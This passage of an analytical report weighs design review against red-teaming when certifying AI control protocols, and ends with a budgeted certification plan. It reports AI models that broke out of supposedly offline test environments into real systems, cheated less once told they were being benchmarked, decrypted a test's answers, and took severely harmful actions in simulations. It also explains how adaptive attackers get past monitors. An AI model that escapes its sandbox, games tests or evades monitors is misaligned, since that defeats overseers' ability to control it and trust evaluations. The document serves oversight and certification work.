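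### How a clean result goes out of date

An unsuccessful attack campaign is evidence that the protocol has no serious defect and that attackers like the red team can't defeat it. The first claim remains just as likely as long as nobody changes the protocol, but the second becomes less useful as attackers improve.

The weaker campaign left a 32 per cent chance of a serious defect. If every real attacker has the same skills as the red team and misses the same things, the company is fairly safe even if the defect exists. If attackers can find any defect, the company faces the full 32 per cent risk, even though the scheme is the same.

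AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks on AISI's hardest simulated network, which is modelled on a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security architecture. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had taken five months to build the network, and its chief executive wrote that he had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

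*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several test conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. One built-in Windows protection was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, and the models had to reach only one narrow goal. A router configuration error, the sort of defect an architecture review would not reveal, also gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended.

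These conditions make it hard to say how a real company would fare, but they don't explain the difference between the models. A certifier who had tested this network with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have seen every attack fail, even though the network had serious weaknesses. For that model d was close to zero, and the certifier could not have learned this from the failed attacks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 a run, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is above 78 per cent.

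Other tests show smaller jumps between the same generations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for cyber ability, reports that success on its hard challenges rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. A new model can therefore make a clean result worthless on one system while barely affecting it on another.

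In general, AI cyber capability is growing fast. AISI measures the length of a security task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task models can complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, and later models exceeded even the faster trend. A certifier who used the November estimate to set an expiry date would have set it too late.

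The objection that safeguards were switched off is also only temporary, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the safeguards its developer would apply to a hosted service. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks. The gap has narrowed since, though AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent advances.

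A clean red-team result for a control protocol can become outdated as soon as the model it governs changes, because that model is the most likely attacker. When the coding company replaces its agent with a newer one, it also replaces the attacker that the red team was imitating, even if the monitor, the settings and the person on duty stay the same.

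## Do findings about software carry over to the oversight of capable AI models?

The earlier evidence should apply to a control protocol's permission checks, network settings and logs much as it does to voting machines. It applies less well to the AI models inside the protocol, which include the agent and often the monitor. Some differences between these models and ordinary software make red-team testing more useful relative to design review, and others make it less useful.

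### An offline environment with an internet connection

The open internet connection in Anthropic's supposedly offline tests was an ordinary configuration defect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which its models got into real outside systems through such a connection, although the models were told they had no internet access. The earliest incident was in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered the problem only in July, when it searched its records after OpenAI reported a similar incident.

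A safety case should list "no internet access" as an assumption. A good design reviewer might have asked for evidence of it and found that there was none. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with the partner that built the environments. A reviewer who compared the two companies' documents might therefore have caught the misunderstanding, as Hoke and Kettyle did when they compared Diebold's two sets of policies.

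A connectivity check would probably have found the open connection within minutes. In such a check, a short script inside the environment tries to reach a few outside addresses, and the test does not start if any attempt succeeds. Anthropic lists checking every route to the internet beforehand as one measure that could have exposed the problem sooner. But the script tests only the routes its author thought of. It would also have passed OpenAI's environment, which had no open route until the models exploited an unknown software flaw.

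| Check | Anthropic's open connection | OpenAI's unknown software flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Might show that nobody had evidence of isolation | Might ask what happens if the software has a flaw |
| Connectivity check | Very likely to find it | Would miss it |
| Red team in the actual environment | Very likely to find it | Would find it only with enough skill and time |
| Red team on a copy with default settings | Could easily miss it | Could find it if the copy ran the same software |

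These entries are judgements, because nobody tried the checks beforehand. If they are right, a red team would have added a lot to a design review of Anthropic's environments, but very little to a design review plus a ten-line script. The script would not have helped in a separate incident during AISI's testing, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

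Running the system was not enough to expose the defect either. The test runs had used the open connection for months and left evidence in the records, but nobody was looking for it.

The incidents also made Anthropic less certain, so in September its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". The incidents lowered confidence as a successful red-team attack should, although nobody had planned them as a test.

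### Models that recognise a test

A capable AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, even if nobody intended it to. Software can also do this if someone writes it to, as California's red team did with a voting machine, but a fixed threshold, such as 90, has the same effect whether or not anyone is testing it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers assembled 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked the models which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

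Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This reasoning holds only if the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not check. The scores also don't show whether a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models mention being tested, doing so has little effect on their behaviour. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to one test saying that the test was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell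 only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and covered one test environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model recognises tests at a significant rate and does not always mention it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes later figures from the card for Mythos 5.2. An automated reviewer with access to the model's internal activity judged that test recognition had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit records, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how test recognition changed the model's behaviour, so readers don't know whether to adjust the audit results up or down.

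A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects someone to be checking, or worse because it expects no real consequences, so test results could need adjusting in either direction. When Anthropic simulated one of the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. In every run with such an action, the model had correctly stated that at least part of the situation was fake, so these rates may overstate what the models would do in a situation they thought was real. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

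Recognising a test can also distort measurements of what a model can do. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search test and decrypted the test's answers. A score obtained that way is a poor measure of how well the model searches the web.

For a control protocol, the effect of a model recognising a test depends on who plays the attacker. In the coding scheme, the red team takes the agent's place, so it doesn't matter whether the agent would have recognised the exercise. This is an advantage of testing a protocol by assuming the worst about the model. But if the company runs the agent itself 300 times and sees no harmful action, the agent may have held back every time because it recognised the test. The upper limit of 1 per cent calculated earlier would then apply only to situations that look like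 tests.

The monitor can cause the same problem if it is a model. It might give higher suspicion scores during an obviously artificial exercise than during normal use, and the red team would then overstate how strong the monitor is.

Test recognition therefore makes watching the agent's own behaviour less valuable, but it matters much less for a red team that replaces the agent. It also weakens a design review if the safety case cites behavioural tests as evidence, though a reviewer can at least see that the argument depends on them. Anthropic's August risk report, for example, lists as a limitation that the company may have underestimated test recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

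### Deciding whether something went wrong

If a tester crashes the monitor and the action still goes ahead, the tester can check the specification and call it a failure. It is harder to judge a monitor that gives a score of 40 to an odd change in the agent's code. The monitor failed if the change is a deliberate weakness but was right if it is only clumsy programming, and two experienced engineers may disagree about which it is.

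In July, Anthropic considered the 2026 incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements. Its researchers still sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, and even about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

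A campaign is less likely to find a defect if the oracle, meaning whoever judges the results, is unreliable. Suppose a red team would trigger a serious defect 70 per cent of the time, but the oracle recognises only 70 per cent of the failures. The chance of finding the defect drops to 49 per cent, and a campaign that finds nothing then raises confidence that the protocol has no serious defect from 60 to about 75 per cent, instead of 83.

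A red team avoids much of this difficulty because it knows what it was trying to do. If its members deliberately write a weakness into some code and the monitor gives the change a score of 40, nobody has to guess whether the weakness was intentional, though the team and the company may still disagree about whether it was serious. Someone watching an agent's ordinary work has to infer both the intention and the harm.

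The disagreements between Greenwell and colleagues' two readers suggest that reviewers' judgements are no more reliable than weak test oracles. Weak oracles therefore reduce the advantage of running a system over reading about it, but they don't make reading the better method.

### A model's code does not show what it will do

Anyone who reads the six-line function from the coding scheme can work out what it does with a score of 70. But the code of the model that produces the score mostly describes how to multiply very large arrays of numbers, and those numbers come from training. So a reviewer can read all of that code and still not know whether the monitor will recognise a harmful action.

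Reviewers therefore lose the advantage that code readers have in tracing a problem to its cause. Anthropic, with full access to Mythos 5 and its training data, searched for the source of the biased reasoning in the incidents. It found training changes that reduced the behaviour, but no definitive root cause. Someone who retrains a model also has to run it again to see whether the change worked, whereas a programmer who finds the raised threshold can restore its original value and know that this defect is gone.

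Researchers can extract some information from a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell test prompts from real-use prompts from this activity. The classifier scored above 0.7 for each of the six models, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. This is useful, but the classifier recovers only one distinction and makes many errors. Anthropic used similar methods on the incident records and described the resulting evidence as weak.

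This difference makes running the system more useful. The coding scheme's safety case relies on the claim that the monitor stops 95 per cent of harmful actions, and supporting that figure requires running the monitor. Design review is still just as useful for the rest of the scheme, including the rule for unanswered alerts and the short program that blocks outgoing connections. A scheme whose safety depends mainly on simple parts like these needs less red-teaming than one that relies on a model's judgement.

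### A fixed set of attacks and an attacker who adapts

The 95 per cent figure came from 200 sample actions collected in advance. An attacker who knows how the monitor works would choose different ones.

Researchers who tried to protect image classifiers had this problem for years. A small change to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Many teams published defences and reported that these stopped the known attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described new attacks on seven recent defences that shared a weakness. The attacks defeated six of the defences completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) described attacks that got past all thirteen defences examined.

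The second result is more troubling for a certifier, because the developers of those thirteen defences had already tried to test them against attackers who adapt. The word "adaptive" in a test report therefore does not guarantee that the attackers adapted well. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general. Attacks on image classifiers are also unusually easy to automate, because a program can try a change, see at once whether it worked, and try again.

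*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also report that language model defences that stop a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them.

If the monitor stopped only 50 per cent of an adaptive attacker's actions, and the person on duty still refused 90 per cent of those, 55 per cent of harmful actions would succeed instead of 14.5 per cent. A design reviewer can ask who wrote the 200 samples and whether they knew how the monitor worked, but replacing the 95 per cent figure with a more accurate one requires attacking the monitor. This history therefore favours paying for a red team, provided its members study the defence and have time to change their approach.

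### AI reviewers and AI testers

AI systems can do both jobs, and at a scale that would be impractical for a human team. After the incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending a minute on each would need about 77 working years. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

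The scan found all four incidents, but its true detection rate could still be as low as 40 per cent, and the people who set it up already knew about those incidents. An earlier AI search had missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of records that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap while assembling records for METR. The reviewing model also came from the same family as the models under investigation, so it may have accepted the same bad reasoning.

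Evidence from other tasks suggests this worry is reasonable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 per cent of the time on average. Chance alone would give a third, because each question had three wrong options. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance.

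Using models from different companies as the reviewer and the tester may not help much. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other differences, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often in the first set, and 7 in the second, than two models from different companies did. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

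Kim and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the marker's own company. If one model writes the monitor's error handling and another from the same family reviews it, the reviewer may repeat the author's mistake, as the railway checkers apparently did with route labels.

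*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even stronger correlation in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation may come from how error is measured. If the error is the forecast minus the outcome, two forecasters who always answer 50 per cent have perfectly correlated errors, even though they share no bias. The human figures come from earlier research, so they may not be directly comparable.

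High confidence doesn't guarantee that a shared answer is right either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports an exploratory comparison in which four models all gave wrong answers to six of 46 hard science questions. When models from different companies gave the same wrong answer, they were often confident in it. With so few questions, not every comparison was statistically significant.

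None of these studies measured whether an AI reviewer and an AI red team miss the same defects. Choosing the same wrong option on a quiz is different from overlooking the same flaw, and a red team gets feedback from the system it tests, which a quiz does not provide. If the reviewer and the red team tend to miss the same defects, the covariance in Littlewood and colleagues' model is positive, and the second method adds less than it would if their misses were independent.

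Suppose an AI reviewer and an AI red team each miss 30 per cent of serious defects, and confidence in the protocol is 60 per cent after the review. The table shows how much that confidence should rise if the red team's attacks then fail, depending on how strongly the reviewer's and the red team's misses are correlated.

| Correlation between misses | Defects that both miss | Chance that the red team finds a defect the review missed | Confidence after an unsuccessful campaign |
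|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% | 83% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 49% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 35% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 14% | 64% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the red team raises confidence by only 4 percentage points, although it would find 70 per cent of the serious defects in an unreviewed scheme. More campaigns by the same model might hardly help. AI systems make both kinds of checking cheaper, but a red team may add less to a review if similar models do both.

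### What a direct comparison would need

A direct test would resemble Basili and Selby's experiment. One group would read the design of an AI oversight scheme, another would attack the running scheme, and both would look for the same planted defects. None of the AI audits described earlier did this. Shenoy and colleagues came closest, but they compared people with AI systems and used research records instead of an oversight scheme.

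If nobody has run such an experiment, any figure for how much red teams add comes from other kinds of system. A certifier can't correct that figure by simply adding or subtracting a few points, because some differences between models and ordinary software push it up and others push it down. The lack of an experiment is also no evidence that red teams add little.

The experiment would also have to be large. Suppose one method finds 70 per cent of defects and the other finds 50. If each method searched a separate set of defects, researchers would need about 93 in each set for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The study by Shenoy and colleagues covered 33 flaws in total. Even a large experiment might cover only one scheme, and the repeated comparisons of inspection and testing are a reason not to rely on a single result.

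## What should a certifier ask for?

Certifiers of aircraft software, industrial safety systems and security products also had to choose a mix of review and testing without measurements of how much one adds to the other. In all three fields, they decided to use both and to do more of each as the possible harm grows.

### Three older certification regimes

DO-178C, the standard that aviation regulators accept for aircraft software, sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from level A, where a failure could cause a crash, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. A developer has to meet 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. At level A, someone other than the author also has to do more of the checking. Reviewers read the requirements, design, code and tests. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests ran. If no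 test reached some code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may have no purpose.

This measure of coverage gets stricter at higher levels. Suppose the coding scheme has one rule, which stops an action if there is no score or if the score is 70 or more. At level C, the tests have to run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Two tests, with scores of 20 and 95, are enough for both levels. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes a third test with no score. That test would catch the failing-open defect. But all three tests would still pass if the threshold were wrongly set to 90, so the testers also have to work from the requirement.

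IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safety systems, sets four levels of reliability. A protection system at level 1 may fail between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed, and at level 4 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The coding scheme's monitor and person on duty together let 14.5 per cent of harmful actions through, so they would not reach level 1. Developers seldom measure these rates for software. The standard instead recommends methods for each level, on the assumption that stronger methods produce more reliable software. Static analysis and testing are "recommended" at level 1 and "highly recommended" from level 2 upwards. Formal proof is highly recommended only at level 4, where the assessor must also come from a separate organisation.

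Neither standard covers deliberate attack in much depth. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, assumes an attacker at all seven of its levels. Evaluators review more material at higher levels, including source code from level 4 and a required formal description of the design at level 7. They also attack the product at every level, imitating an attacker of basic ability at the lowest levels and of high ability at the top two. They rate each attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. A buyer can therefore learn from the certificate roughly how strong an attacker the product withstood.

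| Regime | What people read | What people run | What rises with the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Requirements, design, code and tests | Tests written from the requirements | Number of objectives, independence, coverage |
| IEC 61508 | Specification, design and code | Functional and other tests | Strength of the recommended methods, independence of the assessor |
| Common Criteria | Security claims and manuals, then design and code | The developer's tests and the evaluator's attacks | Depth of the design evidence, strength of the attacker |

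Aviation has the best record of the three. Investigators have apparently never traced a fatal airliner crash to code that departed from its specification. But two Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software followed its specification and pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The ten-minute rule in the coding scheme makes a similar assumption about a busy person.

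Evidence from industrial accidents supports the same conclusion. Britain's Health and Safety Executive examined 34 incidents involving control systems. It attributed 15 mainly to the specification, 7 to changes made after the system entered service, and 5 to design and implementation. The count leaves out defects that reviewers and testers had already removed, so it doesn't show that implementation defects are rare before review and testing. But it does suggest that a certifier should read the specification closely and keep checking the settings after approval.

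Even a demanding security evaluation can miss a serious defect. Evaluators had both reviewed the design of certified Infineon chips and attacked them. In 2017, researchers studied keys that the chips had produced and found that the chips had been generating weak encryption keys for about five years. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on some 750,000 identity cards.

These regimes suggest that experienced certifiers don't trust either reviews or tests alone. They are weaker evidence that both are needed, because none of them is a controlled test of the combination. Aircraft software might be about as safe with fewer reviews or fewer tests, but nobody will test that on airliners.

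### What the AI rules require

The most detailed AI rules are European. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments for developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

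The code requires a developer to justify in detail, in writing, why a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it, and to list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case that states its assumptions. The developer must also test whether its safety measures withstand people who try to defeat them. The more the release decision depends on a measure, the more thoroughly the developer must test it. This rule is sensible for control protocols too, because it would direct most of the attacks at the coding scheme's monitor.

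Outside evaluators normally have to take part in the testing. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough for most evaluations, and expect evaluators to get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards where they need it. A developer can go without outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but then it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. The code separately calls for frequent red-teaming of the developer's own computer security, and for outside security reviews if the developer lacks the expertise.

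The code gives outsiders less of a role in reviewing the justification. It does not require an independent expert to review it, and the EU's AI Office may not receive it before the day of release, so a model can go on sale before anyone outside the company has checked the justification. The chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. The commitments apply to model developers, so the coding company would have no duties under them if it used another company's model.

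California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Under Public.Law's text of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe how the developer approaches using third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of its safety measures. A developer could apparently comply by saying that it uses none. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law sets no minimum for what a framework must achieve. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, defends mandatory disclosure as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A certifier can review a published framework, but it contains no evidence that the measures work.

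New York's law also centres on disclosure, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains, while Illinois has gone further. From 1 January 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must have an independent third party audit them every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audit assesses compliance with the law, and developers publish a redacted report, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. An auditor could probably do this by reading records, and might therefore confirm that a company followed its framework without learning whether the framework works.

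California added two laws on auditors in September 2026. One directs a state agency to convene groups that will write standards for auditors, and the other creates a registry and bars anyone not on it from offering an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The standards will determine whether Californian auditors have to do red-team testing.

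The White House accord of 29 September 2026 sets no legal requirements. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they are working, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The external assessor could read logs or attack the controls, and the reported terms don't specify which.

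The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor may start work a month before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

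| Rule | Written argument | Attack on the safety measures | Outside check | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Required | Required | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary route to meeting a legal duty |
| California SB 53 | Published framework | Not clearly required | Developer describes its approach | Law |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework | Not clearly required | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | Law |
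| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | External auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |

An auditor under the accord or the Illinois law can therefore go well beyond the minimum or do very little more than read what the company supplies.

### A certification plan for the coding scheme

Suppose the coding company gives its certifier 500 hours of skilled work. The certifier sets aside 50 hours until the first results are in, and divides the other 450 according to where defects might be. For each kind of defect, it chooses the method that takes the fewest hours among those likely to find it.

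| Where the defect is | Example | Method | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Unanswered alerts go ahead after ten minutes | Review of the specification and safety case | 80 |
| Code | A crashed monitor counts as a score of zero | Inspection and tests, with mutants to show which tests are missing | 80 |
| Configuration | A threshold of 90, or an open internet connection | Scripts that compare settings with the specification and try outside addresses | 20 |
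| The monitor's judgement | Low scores for harmful actions unlike the 200 samples | A red team that studies the monitor and adapts | 100 |
| The person on duty | Alerts approved unread on a busy day | A drill with as many alerts as a busy day brings | 30 |
| Several parts together | A harmful action that gets past parts which each work alone | A red team on the whole scheme | 80 |

The remaining 60 hours are for a third party to plant defects, score both teams and remove the defects afterwards. The hour figures are guesses, and a scheme with a simpler monitor would need less red-teaming.

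The scripts run first because they are quick and keep the reviewers from spending two weeks on documents that describe a different system. The company then freezes the code, settings and models, and the reviewers start on the safety case. If they find a serious error, such as the one in the engineers' first version, where the main claim was off by a factor of 145, the certifier sends the case back without paying for a red team. Inspection, tests and the staff drill come next. The red team goes last because its time is the most expensive and every earlier repair saves some of it.

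The planted defects complicate this order because the reviewers' report will include some of them. If the report went straight to the engineers, they would waste time on repairs or remove defects that the red team still has to look for. So the third party reads the report first and passes on only the real defects. The red team spends its first 60 hours on a copy that contains the planted defects, then hands in its findings before it gets a clean copy for the other 120 hours. If it had both copies at once, it could find every planted defect by comparing them.

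The clean copy is necessary because a team that gets through using an easy planted defect, such as a threshold of 90, has little reason to look for a harder route and may miss a real defect.

Suppose the third party plants 40 defects, and the results are as follows. "Reading and checks" covers everything before the red team.

| Where the defect is | Planted | Found by reading and checks | Left | Found by the red team among those left |
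|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Code | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Configuration | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Monitor and person on duty | 10 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 22 | 18 | 12 |

The red team found 12 of the 18 defects that the earlier steps had missed (67 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 41 to 87 per cent). If the team then finds nothing serious in the clean copy, a certifier who was 60 per cent confident beforehand can be about 82 per cent confident, or anywhere from 72 to 92 per cent given the interval. The team did best on the kinds of defects that reading was worst at finding. It did poorly on the three design defects that the earlier steps had missed, but that is too few to conclude much from.

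The certificate should describe what happened and leave out the engineers' one-in-a-thousand claim, which nothing in the 500 hours supports.

| Item | Entry for the coding scheme |
|---|---|
| Result | Four testers with the source code and live settings completed no harmful action in 120 hours |
| Strength of the testers | They found 12 of 18 planted defects that earlier checks had missed |
| Models | One named version of the agent, with a fixed set of tools, and one named version of the monitor |
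| Conditions | Threshold of 70, one person on duty, no more than 20 alerts an hour |
| Not covered | Harm from flaws in finished code that the company copies into its product |
| Ends | 30 June 2027, or earlier if a model, a setting or the code changes, alerts exceed the limit, or a serious incident occurs |

The limit of 20 alerts an hour comes from the drill. At two minutes each, 20 alerts take 40 minutes, which leaves the person some slack. The scripts should keep running every day after approval, because an administrator can raise the threshold once the certifier leaves.

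The certificate should end on a set date or when the company replaces its agent, whichever comes first, because a new agent changes the most likely attacker. The EU code, by Samwald and colleagues, uses similar triggers. It requires a developer to update its report when a condition it listed occurs, when the model or its use changes materially, or after a serious incident, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models. Outside attackers also improve in that time. At AISI's February 2026 rate, the length of security task that AI models can complete grows about 2.4-fold in six months.

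### The last tenth of the budget

The certifier still has 50 hours. If the red team broke the scheme, the certifier should spend most of that time checking the repair. If the red team found nothing, the certifier has to choose between more review and more red-teaming.

What a certifier should ask for depends on which defects probably remain and how likely each method is to find them. The figures below are assumptions. The expected number of serious defects remaining is 0.20, which is consistent with the 18 per cent chance that at least one remains.

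| Where the defect is | Expected number left | Chance that 50 hours of review finds it | Chance that 50 hours of red-teaming finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0.08 | 30% | 10% |
| Code | 0.04 | 30% | 15% |
| Configuration | 0.01 | 10% | 40% |
| Monitor and person on duty | 0.07 | 5% | 30% |

If we multiply the entries in each row and add the results, more review would find 0.041 serious defects on average, and more red-teaming would find 0.039. With these numbers, it hardly matters which the certifier chooses, and either would remove only about a fifth of the serious defects that remain.

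The choice matters more if one kind of defect dominates. If the scheme relied more on the monitor's judgement, so that the last row started at 0.14, red-teaming would find 0.060 defects and review 0.044. If the design review had been rushed and 0.16 design defects remained, review would find 0.065 and red-teaming 0.047. This is the reason to hold back the last tenth until results on the planted defects show where the first 450 hours were weak.

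The calculation assumes that all serious defects matter equally and that an hour of either kind of work costs the same. Using AI attackers could make the second assumption wrong. If skilled people cost $150 an hour, 50 hours would cost $7,500, enough for about 44 attack runs at the $168 median that AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra. But AISI's runs attacked a simulated network, and 44 runs by one model would share its blind spots. A certifier who can afford both a person and a batch of runs should probably buy some of each.

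### What should a certificate rest on?

The coding scheme is a good argument for doing design review first. A reviewer could show within minutes, using simple arithmetic, that its main claim was wrong, and 180 hours of attacks would not have changed that. Red-teaming an unsound design also wastes effort, because the engineers will replace the parts that the team has just spent weeks attacking. After a bad review, considerable doubt remains even if a good red team fails to break the protocol.

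But a certifier often can't tell a careful review from a careless one like QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case. Reviewers can also share the designers' assumptions. Running the system for a few hours before the review can show whether the documents describe what the company actually operates, so the plan begins with scripts. The expensive red-team testing should still wait until after the review.

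A stricter view is that nobody should certify a scheme until someone has attacked it. A control protocol is supposed to hold when a capable model tries to get past it, and only an attack tests that directly. For the monitor's judgement, there is no real alternative to an attack. Officials had approved California's voting machines, and developers had tested the thirteen image-classifier defences, before outsiders broke them all.

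A company could meet the rule "no certificate without an attack" with a weak test, though, such as hiring two inexperienced testers for a week. The rule therefore needs a minimum attack strength, which the Common Criteria express as the attacker's ability and the plan here measures with planted defects. It should also allow for cases where little is at stake. If the worst the agent could do were to waste some computing time, a 180-hour campaign might cost more than the harm.

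Edsger Dijkstra warned in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Critics of red-teaming can add that a clean report may do harm, because people who would have stayed cautious relax when they read it. A company can even obtain a clean report on purpose, by hiring several red teams and publishing only a favourable result. Suppose a scheme has a serious defect that any one team would find half the time. If the company hires three independent teams, at least one will miss the defect 87.5 per cent of the time. A certifier who was 60 per cent confident that the scheme had no such defect, and who assumes the published report came from the only team, would become 75 per cent confident. The right figure, given three teams and selective publication, is 63 per cent.

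A company can also shop around for a lenient reviewer, so giving up testing would not solve the problem. It would help more if the certifier chose the team, and if the company had to register every campaign before it began and hand over every report. Samwald and colleagues go part of the way: a developer's report to the AI Office has to include any available reports from the outside evaluators who took part. But that duty is subject to confidentiality agreements, so a developer might be able to leave out the least favourable evaluator's report if it had made that evaluator sign one.
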